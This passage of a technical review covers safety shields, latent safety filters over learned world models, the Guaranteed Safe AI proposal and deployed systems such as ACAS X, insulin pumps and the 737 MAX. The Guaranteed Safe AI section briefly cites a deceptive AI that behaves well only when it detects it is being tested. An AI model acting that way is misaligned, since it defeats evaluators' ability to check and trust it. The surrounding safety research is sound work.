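Using all possible beliefs reduced failures, but on the grid it did so mostly by stopping the agent. With 200 runs per shield, the one-point difference between the last two rows for the aircraft could easily be chance. A failure rate of one in four is far too high for a real aircraft. The guarantee allows this rate, because even a threshold of 0.95 ensures only a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of avoiding failure over a 20-step run. The shield of Carr, Junges and colleagues blocked almost every aircraft run from the start. The calculation with all beliefs was too slow for the two larger tasks.

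Conformal prediction removes the need to model the camera. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses it to make the vision system return a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, and permits only actions that are acceptable in every state in the set. But the guarantee depends on exchangeability, which a change of policy can break.

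### Learning the model during training

Sometimes the only data come from an earlier policy. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) shows how to build a robust shield from such a fixed data set. Across four benchmarks with 1,000 runs each, the shield helped most when data were scarce. In a Pacman task with 118,000 states, the worst 1% of runs with a shield scored better than the average run without one. On a frozen lake with holes, small data sets led to policies that avoided the holes but never reached the goal. The paper's intervals come from Hoeffding's inequality, which is much looser than Clopper-Pearson for rare events. For a single transition with no failures in 100 trials, Hoeffding gives an upper limit of 14% on the failure probability, and Clopper-Pearson gives 3.6%.

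An agent can also collect the data as it learns. According to *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler and colleagues, 2022), earlier work by Pranger and colleagues updates the transition probabilities from observed behaviour and recomputes the shield at regular intervals. Brorholt and colleagues studied this approach in five environments, repeating each experiment 100 times. Their agent knew which transitions were possible but not how likely they were. By default, the agent updated its shield every 1,000 episodes, and the shield permitted an action if the agent could then stay safe for the next 100 steps with at least 95% probability. If no action qualified, the shield permitted those closest to the safest one.

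The number of steps the shield looks ahead mattered a great deal. In the "crossroads" task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long.

| Steps ahead | Crossroads: reward | Unsafe episodes | Gravity well: reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.6 | 40% | 24.6 | 47% |
| 25 | 9.6 | 40% | 22.2 | 22% |
| 75 | 9.6 | 40% | 13.6 | 7% |
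| 100 | 5.1 | 0% | 8.3 | 4% |
| 125 | 5.1 | 0% | 5.2 | 3% |

At the crossroads, looking 75 steps ahead was no safer than having no shield. Near the gravity well, an agent whose shield used the true probabilities earned a reward of 19.9, with 4.5% of episodes unsafe. The agent that had to learn the probabilities was about as safe but earned less than half that reward.

A shield can also be so cautious that it prevents the agent from learning which actions are safe. It cannot distinguish a dangerous action from one the agent has hardly tried, and if it blocks both, the interval for the unfamiliar action never narrows. In one environment, the agent with a point-estimate shield almost never left the area where it started. A robust shield was not always safer. In an aircraft task, the agent found a mediocre route early and kept using it, so its intervals for that route became narrow. The shield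 then rated this route as safer than less familiar ones and kept the agent on it.

Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield on the 5% of steps when it explores at random. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one unshielded action is 99.4%, so the shield reduces accidents during training but cannot rule them out. Their default method of estimating the intervals also has no statistical guarantee. An optimistic shield assumes the most favourable probabilities in each interval. This encourages exploration without letting the agent ignore the shield, but it permits an untested action until experience shows that the action is dangerous.

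### What a shield needs before training starts

Shields need finitely many states, so the designer of a physical machine has to divide its distances and speeds into cells, and the guarantee applies to the cells. Suppose one cell covers every distance from 0.60 to 0.70 m from a wall at a speed of 2 m/s. On the worst floor, the robot needs 0.67 m to stop. If every test stop starts at 0.69 m, they all succeed and the shield rates the whole cell as safe, but a robot that brakes at 0.61 m hits the wall at 0.6 m/s. Smaller cells reduce this error but multiply the number of states, each of which needs its own samples.

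Some of those samples have to come from dangerous actions. To bring the upper limit on the risk of a single action below 1%, engineers need 368 trials without a failure. If the true risk is 0.5%, the robot has only a 16% chance of completing them without a crash, and after a crash it needs more trials. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid these crashes by sampling from a simulator, which can place the agent in any state. For the grid with 225 states and five actions, taking 20,000 samples of each action in each state would require 22.5 million samples. Few physical robots could collect that many. If the simulator's probabilities are wrong, the intervals will be narrow but wrong too.

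Knowledge of physics can reduce the need for dangerous samples. If a shield keeps a separate interval for each state, a test stop 10 m from the wall gives it no information about braking at 0.7 m, although the brakes and perhaps the floor are the same. An engineer who models the deceleration as one unknown shared by all states can test it where a long stop does no harm. This assumes that the floor near the wall is like the floor where the robot tested its brakes.

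## Can the guarantees carry over to agents that predict with learned world models?

Every method so far starts from a short list of physical quantities, such as the braking robot's distance and speed. Some tasks have no such list. A robot arm that pulls a block out of a Jenga tower must keep the tower standing, but that depends on how dozens of blocks press on one another, which nobody can measure. The arm has only the images from two cameras, which contain about 390,000 numbers at each moment.

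A world model compresses such images into a latent state, a much shorter list of numbers, and predicts how each action will change it. In the Jenga example below, the list has 1,536 entries, and no engineer decided what any of them means. Earlier guarantees assumed that the state and the dynamics model were right, or wrong by a known amount, but here both are learned from data.

### How a latent safety filter works

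Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, start from a filter with five parts:

1. An encoder combines the latest images with the previous prediction to estimate the latent state z, much as a Kalman filter combines a reading with a prediction.
2. A latent dynamics model predicts the next latent state from z and an action.
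3. A failure classifier ℓ(z), trained on recordings with a failure label at each step, is positive for safe states and negative for failed ones.
4. A safety value V(z) estimates the lowest ℓ that the robot will reach if it acts as safely as it can from now on.
5. At run time, the filter predicts the latent state that the proposed action would lead to. If V is above a small threshold there, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, a backup policy takes over.

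The value follows the Hamilton-Jacobi recursion, with a discount factor γ just below 1:

V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(next z) }

No grid can cover 1,536 dimensions, so reinforcement learning approximates V and trains the backup policy at the same time. The training uses "imagined" futures of up to 30 steps, which the world model generates, so no real tower falls during training.

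This recursion omits the robust version's minimum over disturbances. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their filter therefore accounts for expected outcomes, not the worst ones. Since V is also only an approximation, the worst-case guarantee does not hold even in familiar situations.

### A crash that the model doesn't predict

Learned world models do worse in unfamiliar situations. Seo and colleagues trained one on images of a simulated car that had to avoid two regions, but the recordings never showed the car entering one of them. When they had the model predict a path into that region, the car "teleported" to somewhere safe in the next predicted image. A filter trained on such predictions would rate the path as safe.

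The same could happen to the braking robot if it used a camera and all its recordings ended with a successful stop. Suppose it brakes 0.45 m from the wall at 2 m/s. On the nominal floor it needs 0.50 m to stop, so it hits the wall at 0.6 m/s. The world model may well generate an image of the robot standing just in front of the wall, because every recording in its data ends that way. The image looks ordinary, so comparing it with the training images would not reveal the mistake.

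### UNISafe treats unfamiliar steps as failures

Seo and colleagues' remedy, called UNISafe, checks whether the combination of latent state and action is familiar, instead of checking the prediction. Five small networks each predict the next latent state, with a mean and a variance. The uncertainty score u is the entropy (a measure of spread) of their averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. For a single quantity, if all the networks predict the same noise standard deviation σ, the score reduces to

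u = −ln[ average over all pairs of exp(−(difference between means)²/(4σ²)) ]

where the pairs include each network with itself.

In the earlier brake example, the five networks predicted decelerations from 3.8 to 4.2 m/s², with σ = 0.5 m/s², which gives u = 0.04. If they had predicted 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 m/s², u would be 1.13. Doubling σ in the original example lowers u to 0.01, although it raises the total variance. The score therefore rises with disagreement between the networks, not with expected noise.

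UNISafe replaces ℓ(z) in the recursion with

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive constant and ε is a threshold. An unfamiliar step now counts as a failure, so the backup policy learns to steer away before the robot reaches one.

Conformal prediction sets the threshold ε. For the Jenga task, Seo and colleagues held out 30 recorded runs and found, for each run, the level that 90% of its scores stayed below. They set ε to the 28th smallest of these 30 levels. With at least 90% probability, a new run of the same kind will have scores above ε in at most 10% of its steps.

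This guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data. It doesn't limit how often a dangerous, unfamiliar step scores below the threshold, and even an infinite threshold, which would never raise an alarm, satisfies it. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) calibrates against missed failures instead. A user supplies an image of what the robot must avoid, and the threshold is set so that the system recognizes similar failures with a chosen probability. But this requires labelled examples of failures, which aren't available for a hazard nobody has seen. Its guarantee also covers only the similarity score, not the learned value that triggers the override.

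### What UNISafe achieved

In one simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table gives the results from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
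| UNISafe with total variance as its score | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe had the most successes but, contrary to the paper's text, not quite the fewest failures. The version in the last row failed slightly less often because it stopped the arm from finishing. With another task controller, which imitated recorded demonstrations, the filter for known failures raised the failure rate from 44% to 51%. UNISafe lowered the rate to 15% but left 28% of the runs unfinished.

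The Jenga experiment used a real robot arm and 720 recorded runs, 90 of which ended in failure. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower, this time with a filter on. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and in 82% with the filter for known failures. That difference is too large to be chance, even with only 50 replays, though UNISafe's true failure rate could be anywhere from 2% to 19%. The test counted only collapses, so a filter that stopped the arm from moving would have scored perfectly. In a separate demonstration, a person steering the arm could still tilt and pull blocks freely.

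UNISafe's advantage is larger when the recordings contain fewer failures. In a simulated car task, Seo and colleagues added different numbers of random drives to 1,000 safe ones. Without any random drives, UNISafe classified states as safe or unsafe with a balanced accuracy of 84%, while the filter for known failures scored 50%, no better than guessing. With 500 random drives, both reached 97%.

If even the backup action scores above the threshold, an extended version of UNISafe halts the robot and calls for help. This suits an arm that can simply stop moving, but the braking robot at 2 m/s needs at least another 0.40 m to halt, so its alarm has to come earlier.

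### When all the networks are wrong together

Like the five networks trained only on dry floors, UNISafe's networks can all make the same mistake. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) tested this with a simulated car that entered a slippery zone, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The images looked normal, all the networks predicted the usual speed, and UNISafe's score stayed below its threshold until the car crashed.

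Cao and Bansal's filter measures the error directly at each step by comparing the latent state the model predicted with the one the encoder infers from the new image. Adaptive conformal inference, which widens an error bound after each miss, turns recent errors into a radius q. The filter then uses the lowest value of V within that radius of the next predicted state. A fixed limit on q keeps the search from reaching latent states that make no physical sense.

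If the latent state were the braking robot's distance, V could be the distance left after stopping. A predicted V of 0.10 m would let the robot drive on, but subtracting a radius of 0.15 m would lower V to −0.05 m and make the robot brake. In the slippery zone, the prediction error rose as soon as the car sped up, and the filter steered the car clear of the obstacle.

This works only if the error appears before the danger. On the wet patch described earlier, the braking robot's predictions would stay accurate until it braked, and by then it would be too late.

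The hardware test used 480 replays of recorded successes and failures in which an arm tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, across four filters and three conditions. When the arm jerked the tomato out, UNISafe and the new filter both prevented many failures. When the world model received images that were ten frames (0.67 s) old, the best of the other filters prevented half as many failures as the new one. In a simulated task with a similar mismatch, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often classified the situation as unfamiliar and stalled, and the new filter completed more runs.

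The accompanying theorem is weak. It limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, but with the hardware settings, it guarantees only that, with 75% probability, this happens in at most 62% of the steps in a 100-step run. It also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may stop being true once the filter intervenes. Cao and Bansal describe their method as reactive and without a formal safety guarantee.

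### Cameras and lidar on a walking robot

When a sensor can measure the quantity that matters for safety, it helps to use that sensor. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, a master's thesis (Li, 2026), compares filters that use a camera, a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) or both. The filters corrected the walking commands of a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot 1.32 m tall. Li trained the filters in simulation, then fine-tuned them with 157 recordings from the real robot. In each of ten test layouts, a bin stood close to the robot's direct path.

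| Sensors used by the filter | Collisions in 10 runs before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning, with a world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Camera | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Lidar | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The lidar made far more difference than the world model, which the filter used only to look one step ahead. One collision in ten runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 45%, so ten runs per filter are too few to rank the better filters. Training also counted coming within 1 m of an obstacle as failure. Even with the filter that kept the greatest distance, the robot's closest approach averaged 0.68 m, so that filter usually failed by this standard.

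### When safe and unsafe situations share a latent state

A safety filter can also fail by blocking safe actions. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, trace one cause to the encoder. If the encoder maps two physical states to the same latent state, the filter must treat them alike. When an action is safe in one state and unsafe in the other, the filter must either block it in both or allow it where it is unsafe. A better classifier cannot fix this, because the encoder has already discarded the information that distinguishes the two states.

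Real latent states almost never coincide exactly, so Mootz and colleagues group similar latent states and actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe recorded steps whose cell also contains a hazard, meaning a step after which the backup policy can no longer prevent failure. They prove that a filter with one decision per cell must refuse at least this share if it accepts no recorded hazard:

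- Let cell j contain aⱼ safe steps and bⱼ hazards.
- To accept no hazard, the filter must refuse every cell with bⱼ > 0, and with it all aⱼ safe steps in that cell.
- The refused share of safe steps is therefore at least the sum of aⱼ over those cells, divided by the sum over all cells. This is the overlap.
- A filter that refuses exactly those cells achieves this minimum.

Suppose the braking robot is on the nominal floor and could drive on at 2 m/s for another 0.1 s. This is safe at a distance of 0.70 m or more, since the robot covers 0.20 m and then needs 0.50 m to stop. Of 100 recordings spread evenly between 0.50 and 1.50 m, 20 are hazards and 80 are safe. If each cell spans 0.25 m, five of the 80 safe recordings share a cell with a hazard, so the overlap is 6%. With cells of 0.50 m, the overlap is 38%. If the encoder ignores distance, the overlap is 100% and the robot can never drive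 on.

Mootz and colleagues compared three ways of using safety labels in a simulated maze where a planner steered a ball past a block. The block was visible to the camera but did not appear in the ball's position and speed readings. They calibrated all the filters to accept 2% of hazards. They also made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other.

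| Use of the safety labels | Overlap | Scene pairs told apart | Safe actions refused | Reachable goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier on the finished world model | 96–97% | 0% | 30% | 39% |
| Add them to the world model's training | 94–96% | 10% | 32% | 32% |
| Train a separate encoder | 44–46% | 86% | 16% | 72% |

The world model's encoder had discarded almost all information about the block. It was trained to support predictions of the next latent state, which an encoder can do well while leaving out information that matters for safety. The separate encoder kept the information about the block, and with the filter that used it, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter. The share of episodes that ended in contact with a wall or the block fell from 48% without a filter to 7%. The other two filters had lower rates, 4% and 1%, but mostly because they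 stopped the ball.

The 2% miss rate is an average over all hazards. Among hazards caused by the block, the filter on the finished world model missed 15%, compared with 3% for the separate encoder.

The overlap is better for ranking encoders than for predicting refusals. It depends on cell size, and a trained classifier can make different decisions within a cell. That is how the filter in the first row refused only 30% of safe actions despite a 96% overlap. The evidence comes from one maze and one world model. A separate encoder probably also discards information relevant to other hazards, because it learns from its labels to keep only what mattered in the recorded ones.

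### How many failures must someone record?

To limit missed hazards, calibration needs recorded hazards. Suppose the filter gives each action a danger score and refuses it at or above a threshold. With n recorded hazards, the lowest threshold that the data can justify is the smallest of their scores. As with the brake tests, an exchangeable new hazard then has at most a 1/(n + 1) chance of scoring lower and slipping through. A miss rate of δ therefore requires

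n ≥ 1/δ − 1

which is 19 recorded hazards for 5% and 99 for 1%. The braking robot would have to pass the point where it can still stop 19 or 99 times, in a simulator or in front of a foam wall. With the minimum number, the single least suspicious hazard sets the threshold, so one odd recording can make the filter refuse many safe actions.

The recorded hazards also have to resemble those the robot will meet. Mootz and colleagues recorded theirs during random actions, but their planner proposes deliberate actions. They leave extending the guarantee to future work.

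Even a valid miss rate applies only when the task controller proposes a hazardous action. If the braking robot's controller proposed one such action on every trip, a 5% miss rate with independent misses would give the robot a 0.6% chance of completing 100 trips without a crash. If it did so on just one trip in 100, the chance would be 95%. The filter's guarantee therefore depends on how often the task controller proposes hazardous actions, although a safety filter is meant to prevent them whatever the controller proposes.

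### A proposal for AI systems in general

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a similar structure for AI systems in general. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines acceptable effects, and a verifier certifies that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification. They argue that testing alone is not enough, because testers can miss failures and a deceptive system could behave well only when it detects that it is being tested.

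The world model would have to cover every future effect relevant to safety, erring on the side of caution where feasible. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a critic calls it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible. Someone asks in another comment there how anyone would build one of human psychology. One respondent concedes that most of the plan is immature but defends using it to secure software. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept probability bounds in place of proofs. This makes verification easier, but a bound calculated from a wrong model can still be wrong, as with the slippery car.

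Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme based on these ideas that runs until 2027. ARIA (2025) explained in an interview that it had stopped a planned machine-learning phase because it expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive anyway. In May 2026, Ammann reported in *Safeguarded AI* that £18 million had moved to tools for mathematical modelling and proof, with cybersecurity as the first application. Ammann also judged that a timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind such checks had become less likely.

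## What do systems in use, and accidents, show about these methods?

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) treats collision avoidance between two aircraft as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Its model covers about five quantities over the last minute before the aircraft would meet, whereas a general AI system would need a world model of almost everything it could affect. Regulators in the United States and Europe have approved the ACAS X standard, and the system is meant to replace TCAS II, which large airliners carry today.

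### Why fixed rules fell short

Both systems warn pilots in two stages. A traffic advisory tells them to look for another aircraft, and a resolution advisory tells them to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains how TCAS II chooses a resolution advisory. The system extends both flight paths in straight lines. If the aircraft will come too close, it assumes that the pilot reacts after 5 s, picks the direction that gives more vertical separation, and issues the mildest advisory that gives enough separation.

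The prediction fails when a pilot does not follow the TCAS instruction. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, one crew received a TCAS instruction to climb but descended because an air traffic controller had told them to. The other crew followed their TCAS instruction to descend. TCAS did not reverse its instructions, and the aircraft collided, killing 71 people.

Engineers later added a rule for that situation, but such changes are slow. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010) describes TCAS as hand-crafted over many years, with the reasons for some rules now lost. The next version took nearly six years despite containing few changes.

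### The model and its costs

ACAS X replaces the rules with a table of numbers. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, list the five state variables of the version for airliners:

- the altitude difference between the two aircraft
- the vertical speed of the pilot's own aircraft
- the vertical speed of the other aircraft
- the advisory now in force
- the time until the aircraft are no longer separated horizontally

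The last variable represents all the horizontal motion, which vertical advisories cannot change. Using a single variable for this motion keeps the table small. The 2012 prototype needed up to 10 million states, and a desktop computer filled in the table in about ten minutes.

The dynamics model treats the other aircraft's vertical acceleration as Gaussian noise with mean zero. It also gives the pilot a fixed chance of reacting in each second, so the reaction time is random. If that chance were one in five, the average delay would be 5 s, as in TCAS, but about a third of pilots would still not have reacted after 5 s. Because the chance is fixed, the table doesn't need to record how long ago the advisory began.

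The designers put a large cost on a near-collision, defined as less than 100 ft of vertical and 500 ft of horizontal separation. Smaller costs apply to issuing an advisory, strengthening it or reversing it. Dynamic programming then works backwards from the moment of possible collision:

cost(s, a) = immediate cost + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × lowest cost available in s′

Here, s is the state, a is the advisory, and the sum runs over the next states s′. This calculation works backwards, as Hamilton-Jacobi reachability does, but it averages over disturbances instead of assuming the worst one. The table therefore minimizes expected cost but doesn't guarantee any limit on risk.

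Some of the results surprised engineers who had worked on TCAS for years. For example, when two level aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, the best action can be to wait, because random motion will soon show which will pass above the other. An early advisory might be in the wrong direction and have to be reversed.

### How sensor noise enters

The table assumes an exact state, but the sensors are noisy. ACAS X therefore represents the possible states as a set of weighted samples, looks up the cost of each advisory at every sample and takes the weighted average. It issues the advisory with the lowest average. This method is called QMDP.

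The braking robot could use the same method. Suppose it drives at 2 m/s on the worst floor, and a crash counts as 1,000 s of delay. It can either brake now or drive on for 0.1 s and then brake. The table gives the delay in each case.

| True distance | Brake now | Drive on for 0.1 s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 3.3 s | 1.4 s |
| 0.8 m | 1.3 s | 1,000 s (crash) |

If the robot's estimate gives a 90% probability that the distance is 1.0 m and a 10% probability that it is 0.8 m, the average penalty is 3.1 s for braking and 101 s for driving on. The robot therefore brakes, although driving on would be better at the more likely distance of 1.0 m. It would drive on only if the probability of 0.8 m fell below about 0.2%.

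QMDP's table is calculated as if the state will be known exactly from the next step onwards, so its values leave out the benefit of any information an action brings. This known weakness would be serious in the light-dark problem, but it matters less for airliners, because transponder replies and position broadcasts arrive whether or not the pilot manoeuvres.

### Retuning the costs

Engineers still had to choose the costs used to optimize the table. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable Operational Performance* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports nine rounds of tuning over fifteen months. In each round, the team simulated ACAS X and TCAS on the same encounters, and experts ranked the faults they wanted to remove. The engineers then changed the costs and recomputed the table.

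The first version reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it reversed ten times in 21 s and still failed to resolve the conflict. The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any second reversal infinite, which amounts to a hard constraint. Early versions also advised too many climbs and descents, so the team added a penalty that grew with the difference between the advised vertical speed and the current one. By the last round, reversals were about two thirds less frequent than with TCAS.

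This resembles the "cost function hacking" that Majumdar and Pavone criticize, but the team judged each change by measuring risk and alert rates on more than 100,000 recorded encounters and millions of simulated ones. The costs have little meaning outside that process, so they don't measure how many false alarms a collision is worth.

Tuning also cannot correct for situations missing from the model. In the 2012 tests, ACAS X issued 38% more advisories than TCAS during approaches to parallel runways, which the model did not represent. The designers made a separate table for those approaches.

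### Safer in simulation, with fewer alarms

The main safety measure is the risk ratio, the probability of a near-collision with the system divided by the probability without it. In the 2013 simulations, it was 1.48% for ACAS X and 3.60% for TCAS. More than half of the remaining ACAS X risk came from near-collisions that the system itself caused.

European investigators tested a later version in simulated encounters equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours (EUROCONTROL, *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report*, 2022).

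| Comparison with TCAS II | Safety | Resolution advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Holland and colleagues, US encounters | collision risk 59% lower | 59% fewer |
| EUROCONTROL, pilots follow advisories | safety benefit 16–24% greater | about 60% fewer |
| EUROCONTROL, one pilot does not | safety benefit about 47% greater | not given separately |

(One passage by Holland and colleagues gives the fall in advisories as 50%, but their abstract and summary table both give 59%.)

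The fall in alarms is more consistent across the studies than the safety gain. The studies used different airspace, encounter models and software versions, so the figures do not show that later changes made ACAS X less safe. The safety gain is larger when one pilot ignores the advice, as expected from a method that models pilots' responses as random. This matters in practice because many pilots do not follow advisories. According to The Air Current, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said in 2025 that only 65% of pilots comply with advisories to climb and 70% with advisories to descend.

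TCAS was still more effective than ACAS X between 5,000 and 13,500 ft when both aircraft carried a collision avoidance system. It also issued resolution advisories in 97% of very close encounters, compared with 85% for ACAS X. The missing advisories were all in encounters where the aircraft converged very slowly. EUROCONTROL found no harm to safety from their absence and recommended accepting ACAS X.

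All these figures depend on how well the simulated encounters match real ones. The designers reduced the risk of testing a model against itself by using different models for the table and the tests. The table is based on simple random accelerations, while the US test encounters came from a richer statistical model fitted to nine months of national radar data.

Katz and colleagues report that the team flew 279 scripted encounters in flight tests. These could not measure collision risk because they kept the aircraft safely apart, but they helped correct the simulator and exposed several performance problems. A nine-month trial with airline pilots then led to changes in the traffic advisories and the tracking software.

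Accident records could not settle the question either. Airliners now have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours, and jets fly about 75 million hours a year, which works out to one collision about every nine years. At that rate, a 20% improvement would take many centuries to detect.

### Approved, but not yet on airliners

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that RTCA, the US body that writes avionics standards, accepted ACAS X in September 2018. The FAA's equipment standard took effect in February 2020. According to Maggard's *Collision Avoidance Systems* (2023), the standard classes a missing or incorrect resolution advisory as a hazardous failure and a false one as major. FlightGlobal reported that a European rule allowing the airliner version, ACAS Xa, as an alternative to TCAS II took effect on 10 March 2025.

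Approval of ACAS X has not led to its use. Maggard's FAA presentation listed no certified units and no applications in September 2023, and The Air Current reported in 2026 that the FAA had still not certified a commercial version. AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026) quotes a product manager at the manufacturer ACSS who expects ACAS Xa to arrive between 2035 and 2040, because current rules require it only on newly designed aircraft types. The evidence for ACAS X therefore comes from simulations and trials, not routine airline service.

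On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington, about 300 ft above the ground, killing 67 people. The accident revived interest in TCAS, which gave the jet's crew a traffic advisory about 20 s before the collision but no instruction to manoeuvre, because it blocks such instructions below 900 ft during a descent.

ACAS Xa has the same cut-off. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026) presents simulations by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator. In them, the traffic advisory came 8 s earlier with ACAS Xa on the jet. Lowering the cut-off to 300 ft reduced the risk of a near-collision by more than 90%. A better table alone could not have given that protection, because a rule outside the table blocked the table's advice.

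That rule dates from a time when transponders could not distinguish an aircraft in the air from one waiting on the runway. The NTSB recommended studying a lower cut-off and requiring ACAS X on aircraft that now carry TCAS. *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (Walsh, 2026) reports that congressional leaders agreed in December 2026 on a 2031 mandate for ADS-B In. ACAS X needs this equipment, which receives the positions that other aircraft broadcast.

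### Automated insulin delivery

Automated insulin delivery is in everyday use. A sensor under the skin estimates blood glucose every few minutes, with a typical error of about 10% and a lag of several minutes. A controller then adjusts an insulin pump. The patient's response to insulin changes with meals, exercise and illness, so the dynamics are uncertain too.

Control-IQ, a widely used insulin controller, predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead. It gives more insulin if the prediction is above 160 mg/dL and less if it is below 112.5. A separate safety module guards against low glucose, and the pump stops background insulin when the prediction falls below 70.

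This guard is weaker than a brake, because the pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered. Suppose the sensor reads 120 mg/dL and the patient has one unit of insulin yet to act, which would normally lower glucose by 50. If nothing else changes, glucose should settle at 70. But if the reading is 10% too high and the patient is 20% more sensitive to insulin than usual, glucose will fall to 49, which is dangerously low. Like the robot with its stopping distance, the controller therefore has to allow for insulin still in the body.

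*Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019) compared 112 people using Control-IQ with 56 using a sensor and pump without automatic control. The share of time that glucose was in the target range of 70 to 180 mg/dL rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ and stayed at 59% without it. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points, or 2.6 hours a day. Time below 70 mg/dL also fell by 0.88 percentage points relative to the control group, so the extra time in range did not come from allowing more low readings.

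No one in either group had severe low glucose. With 112 people, that result is still compatible with a risk of almost 3% per person over six months. One person using the system developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous lack of insulin, after the tube delivering the insulin failed. Better filtering of the glucose signal would not have fixed the tube, so that fault calls for a check on whether glucose responds to insulin as expected, and an alarm if it does not.

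A later study, *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes* (Kudva, Raghinaru and colleagues, 2025), followed 319 adults for 13 weeks. Time in range rose from 48% to 64% with automated delivery and from 51% to 52% without it. These trials measured the benefit to patients directly, whereas no one has yet been able to measure the benefit of ACAS X directly.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

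The 737 MAX had a control law called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was too high. On each flight, MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

Indonesia's official investigation found that the sensor on the Lion Air aircraft read 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it. On the Ethiopian aircraft, one sensor's reading jumped to about 75 degrees shortly after take-off while the other showed about 15. Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault and the NTSB blamed a probable bird strike. In both accounts, MCAS acted on a false reading.

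Comparing the two sensors would have exposed both faults. The redesign that the FAA approved in 2020 compares them and disables MCAS if the readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees with the flaps up. Two sensors aren't enough to identify which one is wrong, but switching MCAS off works as the backup policy because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. The redesign also limits MCAS to one activation per high-angle event, so that pilots can overcome it with the control column.

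The braking robot could use the same check. With two range sensors, each with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, the difference between readings has a standard deviation of 0.28 m. An alarm triggered by a difference of 0.85 m would sound falsely about once in 370 readings. If one sensor stuck at 3.0 m, the alarm would typically sound when the robot was still about 2.1 m from the wall, leaving more than the 0.67 m it needs to stop.

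An innovation check on a single sensor would probably have caught the sudden jump on the Ethiopian aircraft. It could have missed the constant offset on the Lion Air aircraft unless the filter also used other measurements, such as airspeed and pitch. A control barrier function would not have helped if it had used the same false angle of attack, because the aircraft would have appeared close to a stall and the function would have required nose-down commands, much like those from MCAS. Robust control designed for sensor errors of a few degrees would also have failed, because the real errors were much larger.

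Boeing's safety assessment also relied on pilots responding promptly to unintended MCAS commands. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to these commands without simulating the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off. ACAS X's model, by contrast, allows for pilots who respond slowly.

### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, an automated Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The car's sensors worked and detected her 5.6 s before impact, when it was travelling at 44 mph, according to the NTSB's 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

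The software then classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her movement, so it lost the evidence that she was walking into the car's path. It treated an unknown object as stationary and often expected a vehicle or bicycle to continue along its lane.

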